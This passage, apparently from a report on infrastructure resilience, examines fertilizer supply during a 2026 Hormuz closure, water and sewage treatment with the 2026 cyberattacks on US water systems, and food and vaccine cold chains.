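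Estimates of how much fertilizer normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz differ widely. MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026) cites the shipping association BIMCO's estimate of 16 percent of world fertilizer shipments. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports a figure from the UN trade body UNCTAD of roughly a third of seaborne fertilizer trade, or about 16 million tonnes. The two estimates probably count different products. The EconoTimes article also reports estimates from the data company S&P Global that the strait carries 29 percent of urea trade, about 21 percent of traded ammonia and nearly half of traded sulfur.

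These are all shares of trade. Countries export only about 30 percent of the urea they make, so 29 percent of the trade is roughly 9 percent of world production. The statement by Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN task force on fertilizer shipments, that a third of the world's fertilizers passed through the strait can be true only of fertilizer shipped by sea.

| 2026 | Shipments from the Gulf | Nitrogen prices |
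|---|---|---|
| Late February | Normal until 28 February | Ammonia at $475 a tonne |
| April | Strait closed | Ammonia at $740, urea above $850 |
| June | Some cargoes move after an interim deal | Urea eases as China allows more exports |
| July–August | Near zero for much of the period | Falling |
| September | About 71 percent below September 2025 | Returning to pre-war levels |

The ammonia prices come from S&P Global. The April urea price, which was 80 percent higher than February's, comes from the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026) reports that the data company Kpler counted 994,000 tonnes of fertilizer leaving the Middle East in September, down from 3.41 million a year earlier. Ship trackers miss vessels that switch off their transponders,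 so traffic through the strait in July and August may have been somewhat higher than they recorded.

Prices rose less than they did in 2021 and 2022. In May, the World Bank gave three reasons: farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had already bought much of their fertilizer, natural gas prices had risen less than after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some Gulf cargo was leaving by land. Fertilizer was still very expensive relative to what farmers earned from their crops. Oxford Economics calculated that the ratio of grain prices to urea prices in April was the lowest since the data began in 1960, though the World Bank described affordability only as the weakest since mid-2022.

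Prices then fell while the Gulf was still largely shut. The World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026) reports that the bank's fertilizer index dropped 22 percent in the third quarter and kept falling in October, reversing all of the second quarter's rise. In September, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, also found that urea and ammonia prices were returning to pre-war levels. Moreira da Silva said in November that prices had risen by 30 percent since the blockades. That is hard to reconcile with the index, unless he meant particular products or what farmers in poor countries pay.

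### Who filled the gap

Other exporters replaced part of the missing nitrogen. IFPRI found that in the first half of 2026, measured by nitrogen content, China's nitrogen exports rose by about 47 percent to 2.8 million tonnes and those of the United States rose by nearly 60 percent to 1.2 million. The two countries together exported about 1.3 million tonnes more than a year earlier, but world exports still fell by 9 percent.

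Both countries had energy that the closure did not cut off. China makes most of its ammonia from coal, and US gas generally stayed below its February price, while the price of imported gas in Europe and Asia had more than doubled by September. India, by contrast, had been getting about half of its urea through the strait in the spring, according to AgWeb's *Strait Of Hormuz Is Open*. Its own plants also reduced output because less liquefied gas was arriving. A country that builds ammonia plants to avoid importing fertilizer can still depend on the same strait for gas.

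Lower demand probably also brought prices down. Corey Rosenbusch, head of the Fertilizer Institute, a US industry group, linked the fall to the end of the season for applying nitrogen. Some farmers may also have bought less because they could not afford fertilizer. The fall in price is therefore weak evidence that everyone got enough.

Phosphate, the second main nutrient that farmers buy, recovered much less because sulfur was scarce. Refineries and gas plants remove sulfur from oil and gas and sell it. Fertilizer makers turn it into sulfuric acid, which dissolves phosphate rock into a form that crops can take up. Morocco and China, both large phosphate exporters, import sulfur for this purpose. In a July report, S&P Global expected world sulfur shipments in the second quarter to be 47 percent lower than a year earlier, compared with a 24 percent drop for nitrogen (S&P Global, 2026). Sulfur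 prices more than doubled in the six months to September.

The shortage began at oil refineries, which produce sulfur as a by-product. High sulfur prices do little to raise the supply because companies don't pump more oil to get it. Russia had also banned sulfur exports, and Morocco and Saudi Arabia had cut phosphate production, according to Feed Planet Magazine. IFPRI still described phosphate supplies as tight and prices as high in September, when nitrogen was almost back to normal.

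### The harvests of 2026 and 2027

The 2026 harvest was good. On 4 December the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast 3,000 million tonnes of cereals, 1.7 percent less than the record of 2025. It expects people, animals and industry to use 2,974 million tonnes in 2026/27, which leaves a surplus of about three days' consumption. FAO's food price index was 5.4 percent higher in November than a year earlier.

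FAO (2026) expects stocks to grow by 1.8 percent by the end of the 2026/27 seasons, mostly because wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where disruptions are holding back exports. Importers can't use that wheat until it ships. FAO also expects the rice harvest to shrink for the first time in four seasons, partly because of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall across much of the world.

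Many northern farmers had bought their fertilizer before the war, so the good harvest is little evidence of how well the world can do without Gulf fertilizer. The 2027 harvest is a better test. FAO warned in May that the closure could cause a severe food price crisis within six to twelve months (S&P Global, *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger ‘severe’ food price crisis*, 2026). The first six months have passed without one, but FAO now says that fertilizer and fuel costs are discouraging farmers in several major producing countries from planting more, and that South Africa may plant about 10 percent less maize.

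The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts that fertilizer will return to its 2025 price in 2027 and that food prices will rise another 7 percent. In its adverse scenario, which combines higher energy prices, attacks on Black Sea grain ships and a very strong El Niño, food prices would be 12 percent above that forecast and exceed their 2022 level. If the 2027 harvest is poor, the effects of these events will be hard to separate from those of the fertilizer shortage.

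### Why a failure of many plants would be worse

The closure left most of the world's ammonia plants undamaged and free to sell more. Buyers could also use existing stocks, pay for land transport or wait for the price to fall. Substitution worked fairly well for nitrogen but badly for sulfur, and it worked least well for farmers who could not outbid others. All these options depended on plants outside the Gulf still working.

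If many plants failed together, the suppliers that filled the gap in 2026 might stop producing too. If half of the world's ammonia capacity were down for six months, the loss would equal a quarter of a year's production, nearly three times the Gulf's share of urea output, and few plants would have spare capacity. A common-cause failure like this might start with a shared control system or AI model, or with a long loss of power or gas across several regions.

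The length of the stoppage matters more than the number of plants. If a software fault shut down every ammonia plant in the world for five days without damaging any of them, about 1.4 percent of annual production would be lost. Stocks could probably cover that, unless the shutdown came just before planting in countries with little in store. A fault that wrecked compressors or reactors would be far more serious, because manufacturers could not replace them at many plants at once. There is already a small example in the Gulf, where damage to gas fields and refineries may hold down fertilizer exports from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the medium term, according to a BIMCO warning that Fertilizer Daily (2026) reported in June. Reopening the strait would therefore not by itself bring all the fertilizer back.

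## Drinking water and sewage treatment

A fault at a waterworks can affect people the same day, whereas a lost fertilizer shipment takes months to affect what they eat. If the pumps stop, taps run dry once people have used up the stored water, and everyone notices. A treatment failure can be harder to notice if the pumps keep running, because the water often looks much the same even when it can make people ill.

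### From the river to the tap

A water treatment plant draws water from a river, lake, reservoir or well. At the intake, screens hold back branches and fish, and pumps lift the raw water to the plant. Controllers start and stop the pumps to match the flow the plant needs, and sensors measure the level and cloudiness of the source.

Clay and microbes pass through the screens and are too small to sink. Most carry a negative charge on their surfaces, so they repel one another. Coagulation neutralises this charge with an aluminium or iron salt, and gentle stirring then makes the particles collide and stick together in clumps called flocs. A controller feeds the salt in proportion to the flow:

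feed (kg per day) = flow (million litres per day) × dose (mg per litre)

A treatment works that doses 20 million litres of water a day with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre uses 600 kg a day, so a nine-tonne store would last 15 days. The right dose changes with the weather because storms bring more mud. Operators often find it by testing several doses in jars of water, though some works measure the particles' charge continuously. Companies now sell water utilities AI agents for such decisions.

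The water then moves slowly through large basins for a few hours while the flocs sink under gravity. The only motors in this step scrape away the sludge.

Sand filters, often topped with coal, catch most of what is left, including parasites. An instrument on each filter measures how cloudy the outgoing water is. As the filter fills with particles, less water gets through, and every one to three days a controller reverses the flow to wash it. Washing takes power and some of the treated water. If coagulation has failed, fine particles either clog the sand or pass through it, so a dosing fault can show up at the filters within hours.

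Chlorine kills most of the remaining microbes. The share that survives depends on the chlorine concentration C and the contact time t, roughly as

N/N₀ = e^(−kCt)

where k depends on the microbe, the temperature and the acidity. If the works doubles the flow through the same tank, the water spends half as long there and needs twice the chlorine for the same effect. A control loop measures the chlorine left at the outlet and adjusts the feed. For *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, k is so small that ordinary doses of chlorine hardly work, so waterworks rely on filters or ultraviolet lamps. Some chlorine stays in the water and protects it on its way through the pipes.

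Finally, pumps lift the water into towers or hilltop tanks, and a controller switches the pumps on and off according to the water level. Every ten metres of height adds about one atmosphere of pressure. This pressure moves the water through the pipes and keeps dirt out. When it drops, groundwater can seep in through leaks, so utilities often tell customers to boil their water after a pump failure, even if the treatment plant treated it properly.

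Small towns with wells often skip coagulation and settling, because the ground has already filtered their water. They need fewer chemicals than a city on a river, but they depend on electric pumps just as much.

### Sewage, where the buffer is empty space

Sewers run downhill where they can. At low points, sewage collects in a chamber, and a lift station pumps it up to the next stretch of pipe. A float or level sensor starts the pumps. If the pumps stop, the buffer is the free space in the chamber and pipes. With 30 cubic metres of space and 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in, the station overflows after an hour and a half. Sewage then backs up into basements or runs into streets and rivers. If the taps still work, people keep flushing their toilets, which adds to the overflow.

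At the sewage works, screens and settling tanks remove solids, and bacteria digest the dissolved waste. Blowers, usually controlled by an oxygen sensor, supply the bacteria with air, and at many works they use more electricity than anything else. If a blackout stops the air for a day or so, many of the bacteria may die, and their numbers can take weeks to recover, so sewage treatment can suffer long after the power returns. The people affected often live downstream, in towns whose waterworks draw from the same river and must then treat dirtier water.

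The times in this table are rough and vary a good deal between works.

| Stage | Main needs from outside | How soon its loss reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Power, spare pumps | Half a day to two days, when stored water runs out |
| Coagulation | Aluminium or iron salts, dosing parts | Hours if dosing stops, weeks if only deliveries stop |
| Settling | A little power, scraper parts | Days to weeks, as sludge builds up |
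| Filtration | Power, valves, replacement sand | One to three days, when filters clog |
| Disinfection | Chlorine, power, dosing parts | Hours if dosing stops, weeks if only deliveries stop; illness follows days later |
| Pumping to towers | Power, spare pumps | Half a day to two days, but almost at once where no tower supplies the area |
| Sewage pumping | Power, spare pumps | One to several hours |
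| Sewage treatment | Power, blower parts | Hours to days, mainly downstream |

*Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design guide from ten US states and Ontario, calls for enough space to store 30 days' supply of chemicals, though a plant with that much space may hold less. Liquid chlorine bleach also weakens in storage, especially in warm weather, which limits how much a utility can usefully stockpile. Manufacturers make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water, so a weeks-long blackout across a large region could stop the pumps first and the chlorine supply later.

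### How many lives treatment saves

In 1900 many American cities drank from rivers that carried other cities' sewage. Over the next few decades they began to filter and chlorinate their water, each at its own date, and economists have used these dates to estimate how many deaths treatment prevented. In simplified form, they fit

log(death rate) = city effect + year effect + β × treated

where "treated" is 0 before a city treats its water and 1 afterwards. The city effect absorbs lasting differences between cities, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed everywhere at once, such as an influenza epidemic. The remaining term, β, is the change in mortality that goes with treatment.

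In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller studied 13 cities from 1900 to 1936. They estimated that filtration and chlorination together cut total mortality by about 13 percent, nearly half of the decline over those years. They attributed about three quarters of the decline in infant mortality to clean water.

Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) found much smaller effects in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. They extended the data to 25 cities and to 1940, and also studied sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. Water filtration clearly reduced typhoid deaths and lowered infant mortality by roughly a tenth, but none of the measures contributed much to the fall in total mortality.

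They traced part of the disagreement to errors in the earlier study's counts of infant deaths. The choice of cities and years probably matters too, because with so few cities, one or two can change β a lot. Cities that built filters often improved their milk and housing in the same years, and the model can't fully separate the effects of these changes.

Data on causes of death also support the smaller estimate for total mortality. Typhoid caused about 2 percent of US deaths in 1900 and diarrhoeal diseases about 8 percent, so even if clean water had prevented all of these, total mortality would have fallen by about 10 percent. Cutler and Miller's estimate of 13 percent could be right only if clean water also prevented many deaths from other causes, perhaps by sparing people infections that left them too weak to survive the next illness. There is little evidence for this, though some doctors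 of the time believed it.

*Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Michael Kremer, Stephen Luby and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 randomized trials from poorer countries that had recorded child deaths, because most such trials are too small to show an effect on deaths by themselves. Water treatment, mostly with chlorine at home or where people collect water, lowered the odds of death for children under five by about 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 45 percent). Diarrhoea causes only about a tenth of deaths at that age worldwide, so either water treatment also indirectly prevents many deaths from other causes, or chance has inflated the 30 percent estimate. Preventing diarrhoea alone could explain a reduction of 8 percent, the low end of the interval.

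The trials and the American studies conflict less than their headline numbers seem to. Kremer and colleagues looked at young children, whom dirty water harms most, in places where many families had no safe supply. The American totals cover deaths at all ages, most of which had causes other than dirty water. The trials are better evidence that treatment prevents deaths, because randomization separates its effect from those of other improvements made at the same time, though not of how many it prevents in a modern city.

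Outbreaks show more directly than these three studies what happens when treatment fails, because the studies measure the effects of starting it. In Milwaukee in 1993, *Cryptosporidium* got through the filters of one waterworks, and epidemiologists estimated that 403,000 people fell ill. In May 2000, in Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000, bacteria from farm manure entered a well whose water was inadequately chlorinated. About 2,300 people fell ill and seven died.

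The taps kept running in both places, so the unmet need U would have been zero, because it counts only the quantity of water. Boiling the water protects people only after someone has found the fault, and families with electric cookers cannot boil it during a blackout. If an AI agent doses the chemicals, a fault that leaves the water flowing could therefore be more dangerous than one that stops it.

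### The attacks on US water systems in July and August 2026

Hackers disrupted water systems across the United States in the last week of July 2026, five months into the war with Iran. On 26 and 27 July they attacked more than 30 systems in Minnesota (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026). By the end of that week, at least seven states had reported attacks, and the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had described flooding and losses of water pressure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, 2026). By early August, at least 12 states had reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*).

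CISA later counted more than 100 systems that hackers had targeted in July, CPO Magazine reported. Using public reports, the think tank CSIS found 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). Neither figure shows how many towns lost water. Minnesota officials counted a system once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service suffered.

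Most of the Minnesota towns remain unnamed; only four had been publicly named, according to WNOV (2026), a Milwaukee radio station. The table combines WNOV's account with ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) and statements by the City of Maple Plain (2026). For Georgia and Michigan, it uses McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) and AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

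| Place | Effect |
|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant stopped; the tower supplied residents |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automatic controls failed; the city declared an emergency on 27 July and had ended it by 29 July |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Staff ran part of the drinking water system by hand |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Staff switched two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations to manual operation |
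| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station failed at night; the county briefly told people to boil their water |
| Michigan | Nine systems reported attacks, and all kept operating safely |

CSIS rated the Georgia attack as medium in severity and all the others lower. Operators there lost access to their controls, and the pressure drop raised the risk of contamination. WaterISAC shares security information among water utilities. One of its analysts wrote that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for sustained periods, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. CPO Magazine reports no contamination.

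The mild outcome shows that towns with stored water and trained staff can get through a short stoppage, even when it happens in many of them on the same day. It is weaker evidence about how they would cope with a determined attempt to cause harm. Small Wars Journal describes two readings of the campaign, and the effects alone are consistent with both: Iran may have held back to send a warning, or the attacks may have been close to the best it could do.

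In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, which might have improved security, but it withdrew the requirement after three states and water utility groups sued. Hackers later attacked a utility in Arkansas, one of the three states that sued. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) also reports that Indiana, Maryland and New York require risk assessments by law and that authorities knew of no related attacks in those states.

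That pattern only weakly supports such laws. If 12 of the 50 states were hit at random, three chosen in advance would all escape about 43 percent of the time. A better test would compare individual utilities that had done an assessment with similar ones that had not.

### Who was responsible, and what part AI played

The US government does not appear to have formally named the attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by 10 August, US intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign, but officials were still debating which group within the corps had carried it out. One person familiar with the matter said officials might also be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Minnesota's government. In April, the EPA (2026) and three other agencies had publicly attributed an earlier campaign to Iranian-affiliated hackers.

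On 30 November, the security company Palo Alto Networks described a new campaign against water and energy control systems in the United States and Britain. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that private researchers attribute the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, which also carried out the earlier attacks on US water utilities. Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved on to sabotaging computers used for safety, which could make a future attack more dangerous than those of July.

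It is unclear whether CyberAv3ngers claimed the July attacks. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that it did, while McLaughlin found no claim by 12 August. A claim would prove little, because CSIS also notes that Iranian groups may exaggerate what they have done. Iran is probably responsible, but the US government has not officially attributed the attacks to it.

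In mid-August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks, according to Sabin. The warning came about three weeks after the attacks in Minnesota and is not evidence that anyone used the script there. Security experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise attackers need. Using the script this way is misuse of AI by people, and no official has suggested that a misaligned agent chose the targets or acted on its own.

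Defenders are also turning to AI. McLaughlin reports a project with Vanderbilt University, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that protect water systems from attackers in real time. If such an agent could switch off equipment or change its settings, utilities would also have to plan for the agent's mistakes.

### Braham and the formula for unmet need

Public works staff in Braham, which has about 1,700 residents, found the fault early on Monday 27 July. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the attack to 13 July. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Maple Plain's statement is dated 27 July and state officials say the attacks happened on 26 and 27 July.

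Reports differ less on how long the plant was stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) quotes Mayor Nate George as saying that staff restarted it within about 90 minutes. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattack Targets Dozens of Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) says it was offline for nearly two hours. Both can be right if the mayor counted from the discovery and the plant had stopped somewhat earlier. The city also asked residents to use less water for a few hours while staff looked for the cause.

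Two hours is the safer figure for the formula, so R = 2/24, or 0.083 days. The plant produced nothing in that time, so m = 0. The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International, so B = 2:

U = max(0, 0.083 − 2) = 0

The stoppage used about 4 percent of the water the tower normally holds. The plant could have stayed down 24 times as long before the tower ran dry, or for a day if the tower had been half empty. But firefighters need some of that water, and pressure falls as the level drops.

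The other rows below are invented cases for the same town.

| Case | R | m | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.083 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stored water unsafe, two days to flush and test | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pump wrecked, two weeks to replace it | 14 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Pump wrecked, a borrowed pump supplies half | 14 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

A two-week repair is far more serious than a two-hour stop, but it need not leave people without drinking water. Americans each use about 310 litres a day at home, while the humanitarian Sphere standards set a minimum of 15 litres. At that minimum, a stock that normally lasts two days would last about 40. A town could hardly ration water this tightly with open taps and leaking pipes, so staff would have to shut off most of the network and hand out water at a few points. Toilets would need another source of water, and hospitals would need much more than 15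 litres per patient.

Staffing is a tighter limit in a town like Braham. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that by early August the town had disconnected its plant from the internet and its two-person public works department was running it by hand. Any change to the treatment required someone to go there in person, which two people could hardly do around the clock for long.

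Braham could at least recover without waiting for anyone else's pump or repair crew. If an attack had wrecked equipment in 30 towns at once, the towns would have competed for the same spare parts and contractors, and R would have risen in all of them.

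## Refrigeration of food and medicines

Fresh milk, meat and most vaccines start to spoil once cooling stops, whereas treated water in a closed tower stays drinkable for days without power. A long refrigeration failure can therefore destroy existing stocks (the buffer B) as well as interrupt new supply.

### The refrigeration cycle and its controls

A refrigerator moves heat from a cold space to a warmer one. It uses a fluid, the refrigerant, that boils at a higher temperature when its pressure is higher. The cycle has four steps:

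1. A compressor squeezes refrigerant vapour, which raises its pressure and temperature.
2. In the condenser, a coil outside the cold space, the hot vapour gives off heat to air or water and turns into liquid.
3. The liquid passes through an expansion valve. Its pressure drops, part of it evaporates, and the mixture becomes colder than the food.
4. In the evaporator, a coil inside the cold space, the remaining liquid boils and absorbs heat. The vapour then returns to the compressor.

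A refrigeration system typically moves two to five units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. The compressor works harder in hot weather because the refrigerant has to be hotter than the outside air to give off heat. Many systems can therefore fail in the same heatwave. In June 2026, with forecasts near 40 °C in parts of England and Wales, shoppers reported failed fridges and freezers at several large supermarket chains, according to Grocery Gazette's *Supermarket fridge failures expose grocery’s next climate pressure point* (2026).

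A supermarket usually has many refrigerated display cases that share a rack of compressors. *Stochastic Analysis of Synchronization in a Supermarket Refrigeration System* (2015) models a system in which each case has a controller that opens the expansion valve when the air reaches an upper temperature limit and closes it at a lower one. Another controller switches the compressors on and off as demand changes. *Online Combinatorial Optimization for Interconnected Refrigeration Systems* (2016) describes how this maintains the suction pressure, which is the pressure of the vapour returning from the cases.

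*Cooling Under Convexity* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the suction pressure. A lower pressure removes heat faster but uses more energy, and a higher pressure may not cool enough. Better control could save a lot of money, since industrial refrigeration accounts for about 8.4 percent of US energy use, according to *Utilizing Load Shifting for Optimal Compressor Sequencing in Industrial Refrigeration* (2024).

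Load shifting means cooling the food more than necessary while electricity is cheap, then letting it warm slightly while electricity is expensive. Prices tend to peak when the grid is short of power, so a blackout could begin when the food has already warmed, leaving less time before it spoils. An AI agent told to cut the electricity bill would probably let the food warm as much as its limits allowed.

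Controllers also schedule defrosting, because moisture from the air freezes on the evaporator and slows the flow of heat. *Load Shifting Versus Manual Frequency Reserve* (2023) uses data from a freezer in a large Danish supermarket, which normally stays close to its set point of −18 °C. To defrost it, the controller closes the valve and briefly turns on a heater. Afterwards it opens the valve fully to bring the temperature back down.

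The system has to alert someone when the temperature leaves its permitted range. Designers often add a delay so that opening the door does not set off the alarm, but this also postpones the warning when a fault is real.

### Milk and vaccines on their way to users

A cold chain keeps a product within its temperature range from producer to user. The table shows the cold chains for milk handled by a typical large supplier and for publicly funded vaccines in Ontario, Canada. *Vaccine Cold Chain Incident Resulting in Product Loss* (Mackie and Williams, 2021) describes the vaccines' route.

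| Stage | Use of electricity | Use of networked controllers | Transport to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk: farm | Milking, cooling the tank | Temperature alarms on some farms | Insulated tanker, every day or two |
| Milk: dairy | Pasteurizing, cooling, packing | Control of the whole process | Refrigerated lorry |
| Milk: depot | Cooling | Compressor staging, alarms, stock records | Refrigerated lorry |
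| Milk: shop | Display cases, tills | Staging, defrosting, alarms | Customer's bag or a delivery van |
| Milk: home | Refrigerator | Usually none | None |
| Vaccine: government pharmacy | Cold storage | Temperature monitoring | Courier, with a temperature log |
| Vaccine: local health unit | Refrigerators with backup generators | Web-monitored thermometer that texts and emails staff | Monitored containers |
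| Vaccine: doctor's clinic | Refrigerator | Varies; health unit staff inspect the logs | The patient travels |

Most refrigerators would keep cooling if they lost their network connection, but their alarms might not reach anyone. Milk has the tightest schedule, because cows need milking every day and a farm's tank holds only a few days' output. If the tanker cannot come, the farmer has to pour milk away even while shops run short. A vaccine can wait in storage for months, but a few hours at the wrong temperature can ruin it without changing how it looks.

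### How long the cold lasts

The household limits below come from the FDA, the US food and drug regulator. The insulin limits come from the FDA's *Information Regarding Insulin Storage and Switching Between Products in an Emergency* and Cochrane's 2023 evidence review, *Temperature and storage conditions for human insulin*. The vaccine figure comes from Healthcare Facilities Today's *Refrigeration Breakdown Prompts Vaccine Scramble*.

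| Product or store | Time without refrigeration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closed home refrigerator | About 4 hours | FDA |
| Closed home freezer | About 48 hours if full, 24 if half full | FDA |
| Moderna's early Covid-19 vaccine | 12 hours at room temperature | Healthcare Facilities Today |
| Most insulin, in the maker's vial or cartridge | 28 days at 15–30 °C | FDA |
| Once-weekly insulin icodec | 12 weeks below 30 °C | FDA |
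| Human insulin, unopened | 6 months at up to 25 °C, 2 months at up to 37 °C | Cochrane |

People can safely refreeze food that still contains ice crystals or is at 4 °C or below, according to the US government chart *Refrigerated Food and Power Outages*. The chart warns against tasting food to check whether it is safe.

A full frozen warehouse lasts much longer than a home freezer because it has far less surface for each tonne of food. Let K be the heat that leaks in, in watts per degree of difference from the outside, ΔT that difference, M the mass of food in kilograms and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. With 86,400 seconds in a day,

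rise in °C per day = 86,400 × K × ΔT / (M × c)

Suppose a warehouse holds 5,000 tonnes of food at −25 °C on a 20 °C day, with K = 1,400 and c = 2,000. The food warms by about half a degree a day at first, and its average temperature takes about three weeks to reach −15 °C. Food near the walls and ceiling warms much sooner, and an open door or a half-empty warehouse shortens the time.

During the Iberian blackout, most frozen stores kept their temperature. In FreshPlaza's *Major power outage hits Spain, Portugal and a part of southern France*, a representative of Frozen Ibérica said that many large facilities had generators or batteries and normally ran at −24 to −30 °C. The frozen food trade is considering running them at −15 °C instead. That would save electricity, but the warehouse in the example would start every outage without those three weeks of margin.

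Vaccines vary in how much heat they tolerate. Most should be kept between 2 and 8 °C, but health workers in Africa have used a meningitis A vaccine after up to four days at as much as 40 °C. When a freezer holding Moderna's vaccine failed at a Californian hospital, staff noticed with only about two hours left to use the doses. They could still save the doses by vaccinating people immediately. Food shops have a similar manual fallback when a freezer fails, because they can give away the ice cream.

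Studies disagree about how quickly insulin degrades without refrigeration. An Indian study described in *Heat-stability study of various insulin types in tropical temperature conditions* found that insulin content fell by 14 percent in 28 days at 32 °C and by 18 percent at 37 °C. Data that the manufacturer Novo Nordisk gave to Cochrane show losses below 3 percent after a month at 37 °C. The company was testing its own product, but a study in a Kenyan refugee camp, cited in *Efficacy of alternative cooling devices used for insulin storage without refrigeration*, also found that insulin stayed effective for 28 days at temperatures between 25 and 37 °C.

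The smaller losses therefore seem more likely, at least for human insulin. Cochrane's figures do not cover the modified insulins that many patients now use. The FDA accepts that in an emergency people may need to use insulin that has been above 30 °C, but warns them never to use insulin that has frozen.

### What spoiled in Spain

After the April 2025 blackout, Spain's grid took up to fifteen and a half hours to recover, much longer than a closed refrigerator stays cold but well within the limit for a full freezer. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the meat industry estimated its losses at up to €190 million, partly because refrigerators lost power. A supermarket association estimated its members' losses at €53 million or more, and The Olive Press (2025) reported that chilled and frozen food suffered most. Even if the two figures do not overlap, they total only about €5 per person in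 Spain. Most food shops were operating normally the next day.

Some of the discarded food was probably safe. Avianza, the Spanish poultry association, said companies recalled meat whenever they doubted that it had stayed cold. Retailers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland face a similar choice, since food safety guidance there sets a limit of 8 °C for chilled food. Grocery Gazette notes that the safest option is to withdraw food whose temperature a shop cannot guarantee. A fault that only erased the temperature records could therefore lead shops to discard as much food as one that stopped the cooling. This dependency is easy to miss because a shop does not need the records until it has to prove that its food stayed cold.

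### When the controls or alarms fail

The Estonian Health Board lost medicines worth €3 million in June 2021, when its cold store in Tallinn warmed during a heatwave. They included more than 68,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine and at least 32,000 doses of other vaccines, according to Cyprus Mail's *Estonia fridge failure destroys more than 68,000 COVID shots* (2021). The temperature reached 15 °C, and more than 12 hours passed before an employee walked in and noticed the failure.

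A government inquiry blamed the loss of cooling on the building's design and construction. Duplicate monitoring systems detected the heat, but the alert reached nobody. ERR News' *Health Board's cold storage malfunction due to construction error* reports that the alert failed because of incomplete procedures and a faulty change to a name server, which lets computers find one another on a network.

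The underfloor heating also kept running after the cooling stopped, because nobody had connected the cooling equipment to the building's automation system. The Baltic Times' *Cooling gear at Health Board's cold store was not compliant with requirements* reports that staff had not made the daily temperature checks required by law. The head of Estonia's technical regulator thought regular checks could have prevented the loss.

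A research freezer in Canada failed in 2017. Its chillers shut down because they could not get rid of their heat, and warm air then circulated through a room meant to be at −37 °C. The freezer's computer sent alarms, but a corrupted database kept them from reaching anyone. By the time a separate high-heat alarm brought the fire service, the room was at 40 °C. According to the University of Alberta's *Freezer failure results in damage to ice core collection* (2017), the warming damaged 12.8 percent of an archive of Arctic ice. The university then planned a second, independent alarm path. If an AI agent ran both the cooling and the alarms, they would no longer be independent, and a single error could warm the room and keep staff from being alerted.

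Refrigerators can also ruin medicines by cooling them too much. *Middlesex-London Health Unit (MLHU) Cold Chain Incident* (Mackie, 2017) describes how a vaccine refrigerator in Ontario fell below freezing in 2017 before its alarm went off, because the alarm had a 40-minute delay. The health unit lost 5,570 of the 6,070 flu vaccine doses inside, worth C$44,560, and then set its alarms to report faults immediately.

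In February 2021 another of its refrigerators dropped below freezing. Staff arrived within about 40 minutes of the alarm and found the unit at −10 °C. This time vaccines worth C$132,891.50 were lost, or 57 percent of the value inside. Mackie and Williams write that faulty sensors or overactive compressors can cause such drops. Backup generators don't help with this fault because they keep the compressor running. An automatic cut-out with its own sensor, set to stop the compressor just above freezing, might have saved the vaccines before staff arrived.

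Neither Estonia nor Ontario reported harm to patients, and stocks elsewhere probably helped. After the Estonian loss, other warehouses still had enough tuberculosis and tetanus vaccine for one and a half to two months and enough rabies vaccine for about a year, according to ERR News' *Health Insurance Fund trying to replace ruined vaccines*. This left at least six weeks for replacements to arrive before any of the three ran out.

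### Whether lives depend on refrigeration

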